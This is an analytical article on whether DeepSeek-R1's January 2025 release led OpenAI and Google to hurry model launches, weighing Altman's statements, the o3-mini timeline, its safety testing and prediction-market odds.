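# Did DeepSeek-R1 Make Western AI Companies Release Models Earlier?

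## DeepSeek-R1 and the launches that followed it

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem in writing before it answers, and its results came close to those of OpenAI's o1, then the best-known model of that kind. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and charged far less than OpenAI for the hosted version. A week after the release, DeepSeek's app topped Apple's download chart and American technology shares fell sharply. Over the next few months, OpenAI, Google and other Western companies launched new models, and many reports described those launches as a hurried response. People still disagree about whether R1 made the companies release any of them earlier.

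### What R1 was

A conventional chat model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, starts answering immediately. A reasoning model first generates intermediate text, called its chain of thought, and is trained so that this text tends to end in a correct answer. OpenAI publicly introduced this approach when it announced o1 on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose both with more training and with more time spent on each question. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's chain of thought, giving competitive advantage as one reason for withholding the raw text.

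DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the raw form of a general-purpose model it had released in December 2024, and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. A program checked each attempt, for instance by comparing a final number with the known result or running code against test cases, and gave one reward for correctness and another for putting the reasoning in the required format. The training procedure then scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and their rewards differ only for correctness, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The procedure then adjusts the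 model's weights to make attempts like the right ones more likely.

This stage used no worked solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME during training, and its chains of thought grew longer as it improved. Those chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so the team built R1 in several stages, adding a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, more reinforcement learning, and ordinary material such as writing tasks.

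R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam, a little above the 74.4% that OpenAI had reported for o1 in September. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, it scored 71.5% against o1's 77.3%. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own comparison. "Near o1" is therefore a fair description, at least for mathematics, code and science questions. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and that it was weaker than existing models at producing output in a fixed structure.

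R1 differed from OpenAI's o1 more in price and openness than in its scores. DeepSeek (2025) charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much for each. DeepSeek also published R1's weights (the model's parameters), so anyone with enough hardware could run it without paying DeepSeek. The permissive MIT licence allowed commercial use, and DeepSeek explicitly invited people to train other models on R1's output. Alongside R1, it released six smaller models that it had trained that way. Users could read R1's full chain of thought, which OpenAI did not allow with o1.

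### Three DeepSeek dates

Accounts of the episode often speak of "DeepSeek's release" as though it were one event. Three separate dates lie behind the phrase.

On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview on its chat website. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that it matched o1-preview, the early version of o1, on two mathematics benchmarks, and promised open models and developer access "soon". The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* reported that DeepSeek planned to open up R1 but had given no date. R1-Lite was smaller than R1 and built on a different base model, so it was not simply an early version of R1. Still, competitors and anyone else who followed the field could know two months before R1 appeared that DeepSeek was preparing an open reasoning model.

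On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 itself, along with its weights, technical report and paid developer service. Specialists took note, but hardly anyone else did. The newsletter Surface Area observed that few outlets covered the announcement and that shares in Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, did not move.

The market shock came on Monday 27 January, when Nvidia lost just under 17% of its value, or $593 billion. This was a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, and the Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Fortune (2025) reported that shares in the chip firms Broadcom and TSMC and the software company Oracle also fell. The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly called R1 "an impressive model" and said that OpenAI would "deliver much better models", according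 to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models*.

The reaction came a week after the release, probably largely because of who was paying attention. R1 first interested researchers, because OpenAI had disclosed little about how o1 worked and DeepSeek described a similar model in detail. The general public met R1 through DeepSeek's free app. More than a million people downloaded it over the weekend of 25 and 26 January, according to Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*, and it passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded app on the iPhone. A striking cost figure of about $5.6 million spread at the same time. It came from the roughly 2.8 million hours of chip time that DeepSeek reported using to train V3, priced at $2 an hour. The figure covers V3, the December model underneath R1, but leaves out the reinforcement learning that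 turned V3 into R1, a distinction that was easily lost in late January.

The newsletter Understanding AI questioned whether DeepSeek caused the fall in share prices. It pointed out that DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia's chips, and that a week was a long time for traders to take to react to public news. It suggested that word had leaked of President Trump's plan for tariffs on Taiwanese chips, which he announced later that Monday, but admitted that it could not prove this. The objection has some force as an account of the market, but it matters less to release dates. Most people at the time blamed DeepSeek for the fall, and that belief could put pressure on companies to respond even if it was wrong. The pressure from the markets was also brief. Sherwood News recalled a year later that the Nasdaq 100 made up its losses within days.

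### Why the starting date matters

People who claim that a company responded to DeepSeek are counting from one of these dates, often without saying which. OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January 2025, which was 4 days after the market shock, 11 days after R1 and 72 days after R1-Lite. In four days a company can bring an announcement forward, lower a price or open a product to more users, but it can hardly train a new model and test it for safety. It can do much more in 72 days. OpenAI had already previewed o3-mini in December 2024, so by late January only the timing and terms of its launch could still change.

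The choice also determines which launches can count as responses. Google updated its experimental reasoning model on 21 January, and OpenAI launched a browser-using agent on 23 January. Both came after R1 but before the market fall, so neither can have been a response to the fall. They look doubtful even as responses to R1, since they came only one and three days after it.

Counting from November creates the opposite problem, because it includes too many releases. Google released its first Gemini 2.0 model on 11 December 2024 and its first reasoning model on 19 December. Both would count as possible responses to R1-Lite, although o1 had been out since September and gave Google reason enough to build a reasoning model. December announcements would also be less useful as a baseline, because plans made public that month came before R1's release in January but could have taken into account R1-Lite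 and the promise of an open successor.

The right starting date depends on how R1 is supposed to have put pressure on rival laboratories. If they reacted to its technical quality, they could have begun on 20 January or even earlier. If they reacted to investors, journalists and a lost place in the app charts, they would have begun around the weekend before 27 January.

### The launches in dispute

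The OpenAI launch dates come from the company's own announcements: *Introducing Operator* (2025), the o3-mini post (2025), *Introducing deep research* (2025), *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) and the post on o3 and o4-mini (2025). The Gemini launch dates come from Google's changelog for its developer service. All of these launches took place in 2025.

| Date | Company | Launch | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
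| 21 January | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, updated version | Experimental |
| 23 January | OpenAI | Operator, an agent that uses a web browser | Research preview |
| 31 January | OpenAI | o3-mini | Release in ChatGPT; developer access for selected customers |
| 2 February | OpenAI | Deep research, a research tool in ChatGPT | Release |
| 5 February | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | General availability |
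| 5 February | Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro | Experimental |
| 5 February | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Public preview |
| 25 February | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | General availability |
| 27 February | OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | Research preview |
| 25 March | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experimental |
| 4 April | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public preview |
| 16 April | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | Release |
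| 17 April | Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Preview |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also quickly announced that it would add reasoning to its Grok 3 model, Sherwood News recalled.

Several models appear twice in these dates because companies release a model in stages, and "the release date" can mean the date of any stage. Google used three labels in this period. An experimental release gives the public early access to a model that Google does not yet support for business use. In early 2025 Google told developers that such models were "not for production use", that it might swap one for another without notice, and that an experimental model might never become a stable one. A preview is closer to a finished product. Google's *Gemini models*, a guide from later in 2025, warned that previews might also be unsuitable for production and might have tighter usage limits, but said that customers might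 be able to pay for them. General availability means a stable, supported version that businesses can build on.

These meanings have changed. By 2026 Google was telling developers that they could use preview models in production and that it would give at least two weeks' notice before withdrawing one. Applying the later definition to a February 2025 launch makes a preview seem like a firmer release than it was.

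OpenAI uses launch terms more loosely. When it "previewed" o3-mini in December 2024, it showed the model and took applications from safety testers, but ordinary users could not try it. People could use Operator and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called "research previews", but it first limited Operator to American Pro subscribers and GPT-4.5 to Pro users and developers. Releases without a preview label can also be staggered. On 31 January, o3-mini went to paying individuals and teams, and to free users in a limited form, while Enterprise customers had to wait until February and only selected developers could build on it.

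A company can change the timing of one of these stages without changing the others. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash as an experimental model on 11 December 2024, made it available to all Gemini app users in the week before 5 February, and made it generally available to developers on 5 February. R1 cannot have affected the December date, but it could have affected either of the later ones. Google handled Gemini 2.0 Pro differently, releasing it as an experimental model on 5 February and later replacing it with a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. An experimental release is probably the easiest stage to hurry because the company promises little with it, so an early experimental version does not show that the finished product also came early.

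### Three views

Some argue that R1 led companies to release models earlier than they otherwise would have, citing Altman's promise, made at the height of the alarm, to "pull up some releases". Others argue that the launches followed plans the companies had already announced, and point above all to o3-mini, for which OpenAI had set out a plan in December. A third view is that R1 changed what companies charged and who could use their models, but had much less effect on when they launched.

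## The case that R1 hurried the launches

The case that R1 hurried the launches starts with Sam Altman's statement that "we will pull up some releases." Altman ran OpenAI, so he could order the change he was announcing. The statement ended a post on X in which he praised R1, called the competition "legit invigorating" and promised better models. The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'* reported that he wrote the post on the night of Monday 27 January 2025. The copy in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) is dated 28 January because it was already Tuesday in much of the world.

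### What Altman promised

When Altman promised to "pull up" some releases, he implied that OpenAI had expected to launch certain products at certain times and would now launch them sooner. But he didn't name the products or give their old and new dates, which anyone would need to check the claim. Moving two minor launches forward by a day each would have kept his promise, as would moving a major model forward by three months.

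Altman cannot have meant Operator, which OpenAI had launched four days before his post. He can hardly have meant GPT-5 either, because OpenAI apparently had no release date to bring forward. A few days after the post, he said in a Reddit question-and-answer session that the company had not yet set one, according to the technology site Xataka On. That leaves o3-mini, deep research, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini among OpenAI's launches of the next three months.

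BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025) guessed that Altman had o3 in mind, the larger model that OpenAI had shown alongside o3-mini in December. The timing only partly supports this. Altman had said in December that o3 would launch "shortly after" o3-mini, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) recalled, but OpenAI released it on 16 April, 75 days after o3-mini, which is hard to describe as early. Some users got the benefit of o3 much sooner through deep research, which was based on it, according to the newsletter article *Reasoning in High Gear*. OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February, six days after Altman's post. If he wanted to get a stronger model to the public quickly, building it into a product was one way to do so.

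It is harder to tell whether Altman was announcing a decision or calming people down. He had reason to calm them, because DeepSeek's low reported costs had made people doubt whether AI required so much capital spending. Silicon UK's *OpenAI's Altman Promises 'Much Better' Models After DeepSeek Reveal* put the amount that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle planned for 2025 at about $310 billion. Altman answered that doubt the same evening. According to Axios, he wrote that computing power was "more important now than ever before" to OpenAI's mission and that the next generation of models would amaze people. Faster releases fit that message, and he would have been tempted to promise them even if no one had changed a schedule.

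Still, Altman did not need to promise that "some" releases would come early if he only wanted to reassure people. The promise of "much better models", which had no date, would have been enough, whereas customers, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could start looking for early releases within days. The effect on staff matters most here, because the promise gave them a reason to hurry even if he had settled nothing before posting it. The future tense and the vague "some" suggest that he had decided in principle to release products early but had not yet chosen which ones. If so, the post is good evidence that OpenAI meant to hurry, but much weaker evidence that any particular launch came early.

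Not every outlet reported Altman's promise to speed up some releases. Silicon UK put it near the top of its story, writing that OpenAI would "fast-track" some releases. *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI*, in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, reported that the company would accelerate some upcoming products. Axios mentioned only a pledge of better models. None of these outlets offered information beyond Altman's own posts, so their reports add no evidence that OpenAI was speeding up.

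### The report that o3-mini came early

A more specific claim appeared on 31 January, the day OpenAI launched o3-mini. The technology news site SiliconANGLE, citing a report in Wired, wrote that OpenAI had brought the model's release date forward in response to R1. According to SiliconANGLE, the Wired report relied on unnamed sources for its account of how OpenAI developed its reasoning models.

SiliconANGLE did not give the original launch date, so the shift could have been two days or six weeks. A two-day change might have required a few engineers to work a weekend, while a six-week change would probably have cut into testing. SiliconANGLE also did not say when OpenAI made the decision, so it is unclear whether the company was reacting to R1 itself or to the market shock.

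The unnamed sources do seem to have known OpenAI from the inside. According to SiliconANGLE, they said that OpenAI had deployed o1 on software it had not designed for commercial use, and had given up some "experimental rigor" to move faster. OpenAI had a second, more reliable set of software, and employees thought that an effort to merge the two had never been completed. Researchers and engineers would know such things, and they would often know their own deadlines, but not necessarily why managers had changed them. People who complain that a company sacrifices care for speed may also be inclined to see haste in its next launch. OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, so the sources' account suggests that it could be hasty without pressure from DeepSeek.

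SiliconANGLE's article also contains errors that make it unwise to rely on its exact wording. It says that o3-mini "improved" on a mathematics exam, although the scores it gives fell from 83.6 to 79.6. It also describes the model as generally available to developers, when only selected ones had access. Neither error concerns the release date, but both suggest hasty writing.

Silicon UK, The Standard and BGR provided no independent confirmation, because they were all interpreting Altman's post. Shortly before the launch, BGR even wrote in *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* that the arrival of the o3 models was not necessarily connected with R1. OpenAI maintained that o3-mini had come out on its original schedule, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*. If the company was right, Altman must have been promising to pull up other releases.

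The claim about o3-mini is still plausible, because AI companies often have a finished or nearly finished model that they have not yet released. OpenAI already had test results for o3-mini in December. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, Altman told the analyst Ben Thompson that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 around August 2022 and planned to launch it the following January, about five months later. Companies use such gaps for safety tests, product work and finding enough computers to serve the model, and a company that feels threatened can shorten them. Silicon UK reported that Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, told reporters in January 2025 that DeepSeek was "on par with where we were a number of months ago". Weil had an interest in playing down a rival, but if he was even roughly right, OpenAI had something newer that it could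 release.

The way OpenAI launched o3-mini is also slight evidence of hurry. OpenAI staggered access and called the model's web search an "early prototype", whereas a company working to a fixed date in late January might have had everything ready. But OpenAI often releases unfinished products. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Lenny's Podcast in August 2025 that with AI, a team cannot know what to polish until after it has shipped the product. Even if OpenAI did hurry, these details don't show whether R1 was the cause.

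### What Altman has said since

Altman has talked about DeepSeek in at least two long interviews. He was better placed than anyone to know whether OpenAI had changed its release dates, but he also had an interest in presenting the company as quick to learn and never in real trouble.

In a March 2025 interview with Stratechery, Sam Altman called the episode a "good wake-up call". He thought R1 had become famous because DeepSeek put a very strong model in its free service and showed users the chain of thought, which OpenAI hid, rather than because of the model's ability. He concluded that hiding a feature leaves room for a competitor to have a viral moment, and said he had begun to think differently about what OpenAI gave to free users. These remarks concern what OpenAI offered and to whom. He did not say that OpenAI had launched anything early, although the interview took place only about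 two weeks after GPT-4.5 came out, when any hurried launches would have been fresh in his mind.

Altman spoke loosely about timing elsewhere in the same interview. When Thompson pressed him about GPT-5, he said the wait "won't be super long", and OpenAI launched it about five months later, in August. He gave no date, so his answer may not have been misleading, but it is a reason not to read much precision into "pull up some releases".

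Altman went further in December 2025, in an interview for the Big Technology Podcast (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*). OpenAI was then in a "code red", an internal alert he had declared after Google released Gemini 3. He called such alerts fairly frequent and low in stakes, and cited DeepSeek as an earlier competitive threat that OpenAI had acted on quickly. He compared responding to these threats to acting at the start of a pandemic, when early action is worth far more than later action and most people do too little.

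In *Sam Altman admits OpenAI has declared 'code red' multiple times this year*, Okemwa understood Altman to be revealing that OpenAI had declared a code red over DeepSeek at the beginning of 2025. That is probably correct, but Altman may not have volunteered it. The remark that there had been a code red "back then, too" sounds like Kantrowitz's prompt, to which Altman answered "Yeah" before moving on to pandemics. Still, he did not correct it, and he went on to say that both Gemini 3 and DeepSeek had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's "product offering strategy". So he accepted that the company went on alert after R1, which makes it much harder to argue that his January post was only for show.

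He also said that code reds had historically lasted six or eight weeks. If OpenAI declared one on 27 January, it would have ended between 10 and 24 March. OpenAI launched o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 before then, and o3 and o4-mini three weeks or more afterwards. An alert was therefore most likely to have affected the first three launches, but this is only a rough guide because Altman did not date the DeepSeek alert.

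### What a code red changes

Whether a "code red" alert moves release dates depends on how it changes what staff do. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that management explicitly tells employees to drop lower-priority work and concentrate on one goal. He confirmed that OpenAI had done this before December 2025. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told a conference that month that the alert was about improving the models faster in a few areas, and that OpenAI would soon release "a really exciting series of things" (Fortune, 2025). Like Altman in January, Lightcap responded to a rival's success by publicly promising new products without giving dates.

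Moving people onto one goal should speed up that goal and delay other work. In December 2025 OpenAI delayed work on advertising and AI agents to concentrate on ChatGPT, according to Okemwa, and GPT-5.2 followed within days. If the company did the same after R1, some of its launches came sooner and others came later or not at all. Outsiders would see the earlier launches cluster in the weeks after the alert, but they wouldn't notice a product that slipped from February to May if OpenAI had never announced it for February. A burst of launches in early 2025 could therefore be evidence that OpenAI hurried, without showing that it released more, or faster, over the year as a whole.

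Chen's other remarks fit this case less well. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), recorded a few days after Gemini 3 came out, he said it was important not to get caught up in competition. A company could always ship a small update and lead for a few weeks, he argued, but this was no way to do long-term research. He said OpenAI used more of its computing power to explore new ideas than to train the models it released. Chen is well placed to know, since every month or two he and a colleague rank about 300 research projects and divide computing power among them. But he was also competing with Meta for recruits at the time, so he had good reason to describe OpenAI as a place for patient research.

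Within about two weeks of that conversation, OpenAI was in code red. The two facts are consistent if research follows its own course while product teams respond to rivals. Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI already had internal models as good as Gemini 3 and expected to release them soon. If R1 hurried any launches, it most plausibly also did so by persuading managers to release a model that researchers had already built.

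Turley's account complicates this view. He told Lenny's Podcast that he saw setting the pace as part of his role and that he likes to ask "Why can't we do this now?" The host said Weil had told him to ask about the principle "Is it maximally accelerated?" As head of ChatGPT, Turley would know when its features launched, although he too had an interest in making the company sound energetic. He was describing a permanent habit, not a response to DeepSeek. If OpenAI's teams were already launching things as soon as they could, R1 could not have sped them up much. But they cannot always have been working at full speed, because declaring a code red would then have achieved nothing.

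### Former employees

Former employees can speak more freely than executives, but the best-known departures bear only indirectly on R1. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had spent four years at OpenAI, announced his departure on 27 January and wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. He had left in mid-November, before R1 and even R1-Lite, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'*. He can therefore testify that the race already felt fast, but not that DeepSeek made it faster. Readers could easily have thought he was describing OpenAI's reaction to R1, because Fortune (2025) reported his remarks on 28 January alongside Altman's reply to DeepSeek and a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a race "towards the edge of a cliff".

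Jerry Tworek, who worked on the research that became o1, would have been much better placed to know how OpenAI handled its reasoning models. In an interview covered by The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he said he left to do risky basic research, which he thought was no longer possible at a company that put measures such as user growth first. This supports the idea that commercial pressure shaped OpenAI's decisions, but his account does not link that pressure to DeepSeek, and the rival he described as catching up was Google. He had just quit over the company's priorities, so he was not a neutral judge of them.

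### The missing date

When these people talked about DeepSeek or OpenAI's pace, none of them gave the launch date that OpenAI had planned for o3-mini or any other model before R1 appeared. They spoke of urgency, focus and lessons learned. Altman's post is the only statement cited here in which a named insider said OpenAI would change the timing of releases because of R1, and he wrote it before those releases.

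OpenAI's insiders can be much more precise about an early launch, as they have been about ChatGPT's. Altman told Stratechery that the company originally planned to release a chatbot together with GPT-4, which it then expected to launch in January 2023. Most people at the company thought the older GPT-3.5 was too weak to impress anyone. But Altman worried about the shock of releasing a far better model and a chat interface at once, so he decided to release the chatbot first, with GPT-3.5, before the holidays. ChatGPT came out in late November 2022, and Turley remembers giving the team ten days to ship it.

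The ChatGPT story also shows that OpenAI could release a product in ten days when the model already existed. The company could therefore easily have hurried o3-mini in the 11 days after R1, and Altman had publicly promised to hurry something. But no named insider has said what the release plan for o3-mini was before R1.

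## The case that o3-mini kept to its schedule

People who doubt that R1 hurried o3-mini rely mainly on the timeline of OpenAI's announcements and release. Altman said in December 2024 that o3-mini would launch around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, he said it would ship in about two weeks. OpenAI released it two weeks later, on 31 January.

### From the preview to the launch

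OpenAI showed o3-mini on Friday 20 December 2024, the last of its twelve days of announcements that month. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) described the event as it happened in *Live blog*. The model already worked, and during the event it wrote a program that could send requests to o3-mini through OpenAI's developer service, which the presenters then ran. OpenAI also reported how reliably o3-mini called outside functions and produced output in a fixed structure, features that matter mostly to businesses building on a model. The company was clearly preparing a product as well as presenting a research result.

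At the end of the broadcast, Altman said OpenAI planned to launch o3-mini "around the end of January". Safety researchers could apply from that day until 10 January to test the model.

Outside testing began before that deadline. On 4 January, OpenAI put a nearly finished version of o3-mini into an online contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which people try to make AI models break their own rules.

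On Friday 17 January, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had "now finalized a version" of o3-mini and was beginning the release process, and that he expected to ship it in "~a couple of weeks". He thanked the outside safety researchers who had tested the model and said that, because of feedback, OpenAI would launch it in ChatGPT and for developers at the same time. He did not say who would get it, and Windows Central's *It's very good* (2025), which reproduced the post in full, thought it unclear whether free users would.

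Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025) covered the post the same day, three days before DeepSeek released R1, and mentioned the earlier plan to launch by the end of January. Reuters had therefore reported both versions of the target by then, so OpenAI could not have invented the plan after R1's release to appear unhurried.

OpenAI launched o3-mini on Friday 31 January, 42 days after the preview and 14 days after Altman's update. Epoch AI's *o3-mini*, an entry in the research group's database of models, gives the same date. The public target, "around the end of January", was not an exact date, so the slippage (the number of days between the target and the release) is approximate, but it was zero or very close to it.

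OpenAI met its target date for o3-mini but only partly kept Altman's promise to serve ChatGPT users and developers together. On launch day, it gave access only to selected developers in usage tiers 3 to 5.

### Testing before and after R1

In a post on 17 January, Altman thanked outside researchers for testing they had already done. R1 came out three days later, so it cannot have led OpenAI to cut that testing short. If OpenAI rushed the researchers, it did so to meet the timetable it set in December. Altman posted only four weeks after the preview, with Christmas and New Year in between, and anyone who applied on the last day had at most a week with the model by then.

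OpenAI (2025) gave more detail in o3-mini's system card, the safety report it published with the model on 31 January. It had tested two checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. The outside testers used one that OpenAI called near-final. The launched version had the same base model, with small improvements from further training, and OpenAI concluded that the testers' findings still applied to it.

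Those findings gave OpenAI little reason to delay. Testers who compared anonymous answers from o3-mini, o1 and GPT-4o judged o3-mini about as safe as o1 and much safer than GPT-4o. In the Gray Swan contest, the average attacker succeeded 3.6% of the time against o3-mini, compared with 3.7% against o1-mini, 4.0% against GPT-4o and 1.9% against o1, three models that OpenAI had already released.

The system card leaves open the possibility that R1 affected the testing. OpenAI gave a start date for the Gray Swan contest but no end date, and no date for the side-by-side comparison. Altman's thanks suggest that both had finished by 17 January, but some testing may have continued. More importantly, OpenAI ran most of its own tests on the launched version, including what it called "a final sweep before model launch", and did not say when. If the version that Altman called final on 17 January was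 the one OpenAI launched, much of this work probably took place in the 14 days before release, and R1 was out for 11 of them. If OpenAI was in a hurry, it could have shortened the final sweep or the review that followed it.

Still, some of the tests took too long for OpenAI to have arranged them all in response to the market shock. Seven biologists spent a week answering questions about biological threats using a version of o3-mini that had no safety training. Even if they finished on the day of the launch, they must have started by about 24 January, three days before the shock. After training and a 20-question screening quiz, ten specialists in nuclear and radiological weapons held 123 conversations with the same kind of model. They rated eight as high risk, but other experts reviewed those eight and lowered every rating. OpenAI could conceivably have fitted all this into the 11 days after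 R1, but it is much more likely that the work was already under way.

That suggests OpenAI was preparing to launch o3-mini soon, though not necessarily on 31 January. A company aiming for mid-February might have run the same studies at the same time.

The last formal step was a review by OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommends risk ratings for its models. The group rated o3-mini as medium risk overall. It was the first OpenAI model to reach medium risk for autonomy, which covers skills such as writing software and helping with AI research. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release a model rated medium after safety measures, so the rating did not block the release. OpenAI did not say when the group met. If R1 sped up any part of the safety process, it could plausibly have been this review, because managers can bring a meeting forward more easily than a week-long study.

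Two details in the card bear on what may have changed late. In one table of results, OpenAI labelled the model "o3-mini-jan31-release", so whoever prepared the table knew the launch date, though they may have learned it weeks before or on the day itself. OpenAI also wrote in the card that it planned to let o3-mini search the internet, while in the launch post, published the same day, it announced that the model already could. Perhaps the company added search to the launch after its staff had written that part of the card. But the version that outside testers used in the side-by-side comparison could already browse the web, so OpenAI did not think of search at the last minute. The card and the post may differ only because staff wrote the card before launch day.

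### OpenAI's denial

SiliconANGLE had relayed the anonymous claim that OpenAI brought the date forward. *Reasoning in High Gear* reports that OpenAI maintained o3-mini launched on its original schedule. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, because a company that keeps to its plans looks stronger than one that changes them in alarm. But the launch did match the only schedule OpenAI had published before R1, which Altman gave in December and renewed in January. The denial is also compatible with his promise to "pull up some releases", because o3-mini was already due that week.

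Journalists who compared the launch with the earlier announcements also found the date unremarkable. A Bloomberg article, published by Gulf News as *OpenAI releases cheaper model in wake of DeepSeek*, said "the timing is expected" because OpenAI had announced the launch the previous year, and noted that it coincided with a panic in the industry over DeepSeek. BGR had predicted shortly beforehand that the launch would happen on schedule. AI News' *o3-mini launches, OpenAI on "wrong side of history"* (2025), a newsletter that summarises online discussion of AI, wrote that OpenAI had released the model as it had planned to before the "drama" over R1. It thought the company had responded to DeepSeek mainly with lower prices and a promise to show more of its models' reasoning.

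Bloomberg and AI News agreed that OpenAI had met its public target, but this adds little to the announcements themselves, because anyone could check the release against Altman's posts. Neither reported what date OpenAI's staff were working to in the third week of January, which is what the anonymous claim is about. Reddit users could not settle that question either. In a discussion that AI News summarised, one user pointed out that OpenAI had set the timetable before DeepSeek's announcement, while others still suspected that DeepSeek had sped up the launch.

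Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI was in talks to raise $40 billion at a valuation of up to $300 billion. The talks gave the company a reason to meet its target regardless of R1, because missing a date it had confirmed two weeks earlier would have looked bad to investors. But R1 would have made a delay more embarrassing, so the two pressures are hard to separate.

### A target that could have slipped

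The strongest objection to the argument from dates is that OpenAI might have missed its target if R1 had not appeared. Companies often miss dates they have announced. Suppose that by mid-January, OpenAI's staff privately expected to launch o3-mini in early February, but managers insisted on returning to 31 January after R1 came out. R1 would then have made the release earlier, even though the public record showed no change. OpenAI could truthfully say that it had kept to the schedule Altman gave in December, and employees could tell a reporter, also truthfully, that it had brought the date forward from the later one they had been working to.

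Even if OpenAI had not delayed o3-mini before, it could also have brought the launch forward, because the public target was loose. "Around the end of January" and "~a couple of weeks" from 17 January would both cover roughly 27 January to 7 February. If managers had moved a launch planned for Tuesday 4 February to Friday 31 January, nobody outside the company would have noticed.

A third possibility is that the anonymous sources were talking about only part of the launch. OpenAI might have planned to open o3-mini to ChatGPT users and all developers together in early February, as Altman had promised, and then decided to launch on 31 January with the part that was ready. That would explain why only some developers had access at first. But companies also limit access to a new model when they don't have enough computers to serve everyone, so the restriction is weak evidence that the date moved.

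Altman's update is good evidence that o3-mini was not running late, at least on 17 January. By then OpenAI had a version it considered final, and the outside researchers had tested the model. No rival had yet forced Altman to reassure anyone, and he could have given a vaguer date or none. Instead he gave a period short enough that people could hold him to it within the month.

### How likely was a delay?

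Prediction markets can give an estimate of how likely people thought it was, before R1, that OpenAI would launch o3-mini on time. Traders buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so a share's price roughly reflects the probability they assign to the event. If R1 changed their expectations, the price should move after 20 January.

On Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money, traders in the market *When will OpenAI's o3 model release to ChatGPT Plus users?* (2024) at one point gave an 8% chance that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan would have the full o3 before February 2025, a 42% chance before April and a 66% chance before June. The 8% is consistent with Altman's timetable, since he had said that o3 would come after o3-mini. The 42% suggests more doubt, because traders thought it more likely than not that Plus subscribers would still be waiting two months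 after o3-mini's target date. They were right to be cautious, since o3 didn't come out until mid-April.

These prices may be low partly because some traders expected OpenAI to reserve o3 for its $200-a-month Pro plan at first, not because they expected a late launch. But at least some observers doubted the company's announcements about timing. One trader wrote that the odds were not higher because trust in OpenAI was low after Sora, a video generator that the company had shown in February 2024 and released to the public only that December.

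Traders' doubts about the full o3 don't necessarily apply to o3-mini, which was smaller, cheaper to run and had a more definite release date from OpenAI. Manifold had a similar market on o3-mini, and its probability just before 20 January would be more useful. A probability of 90% would mean traders saw little chance of a delay for R1 to prevent, while 50% would make the anonymous claim much easier to believe.

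A price rise after 20 January would be harder to interpret. Traders might have been reacting to R1, to Altman's promise of 27 January, or to leaks about a launch that was coming anyway. The price could also have fallen because the end of the month was approaching without a release. Only a clear jump on 20 or 21 January, with no other news about o3-mini, would suggest that traders thought R1 had made an on-time launch more likely, and even then they could have been wrong.

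Without the price from before R1, any calculation has to start from an assumption. Suppose OpenAI had a 75% chance of launching o3-mini by 31 January without R1, and that if the model was running late, there was a 50% chance that R1 would push OpenAI to meet the date anyway. The total chance of an on-time launch would then be 75% plus half of the remaining 25%, or 87.5%. R1 would be responsible for 12.5 of those 87.5 percentage points, or one-seventh. So, given that o3-mini launched on time, there would be about a 14% chance that it would have been late without R1. If the first figure were 50%, that chance would rise to one-third.

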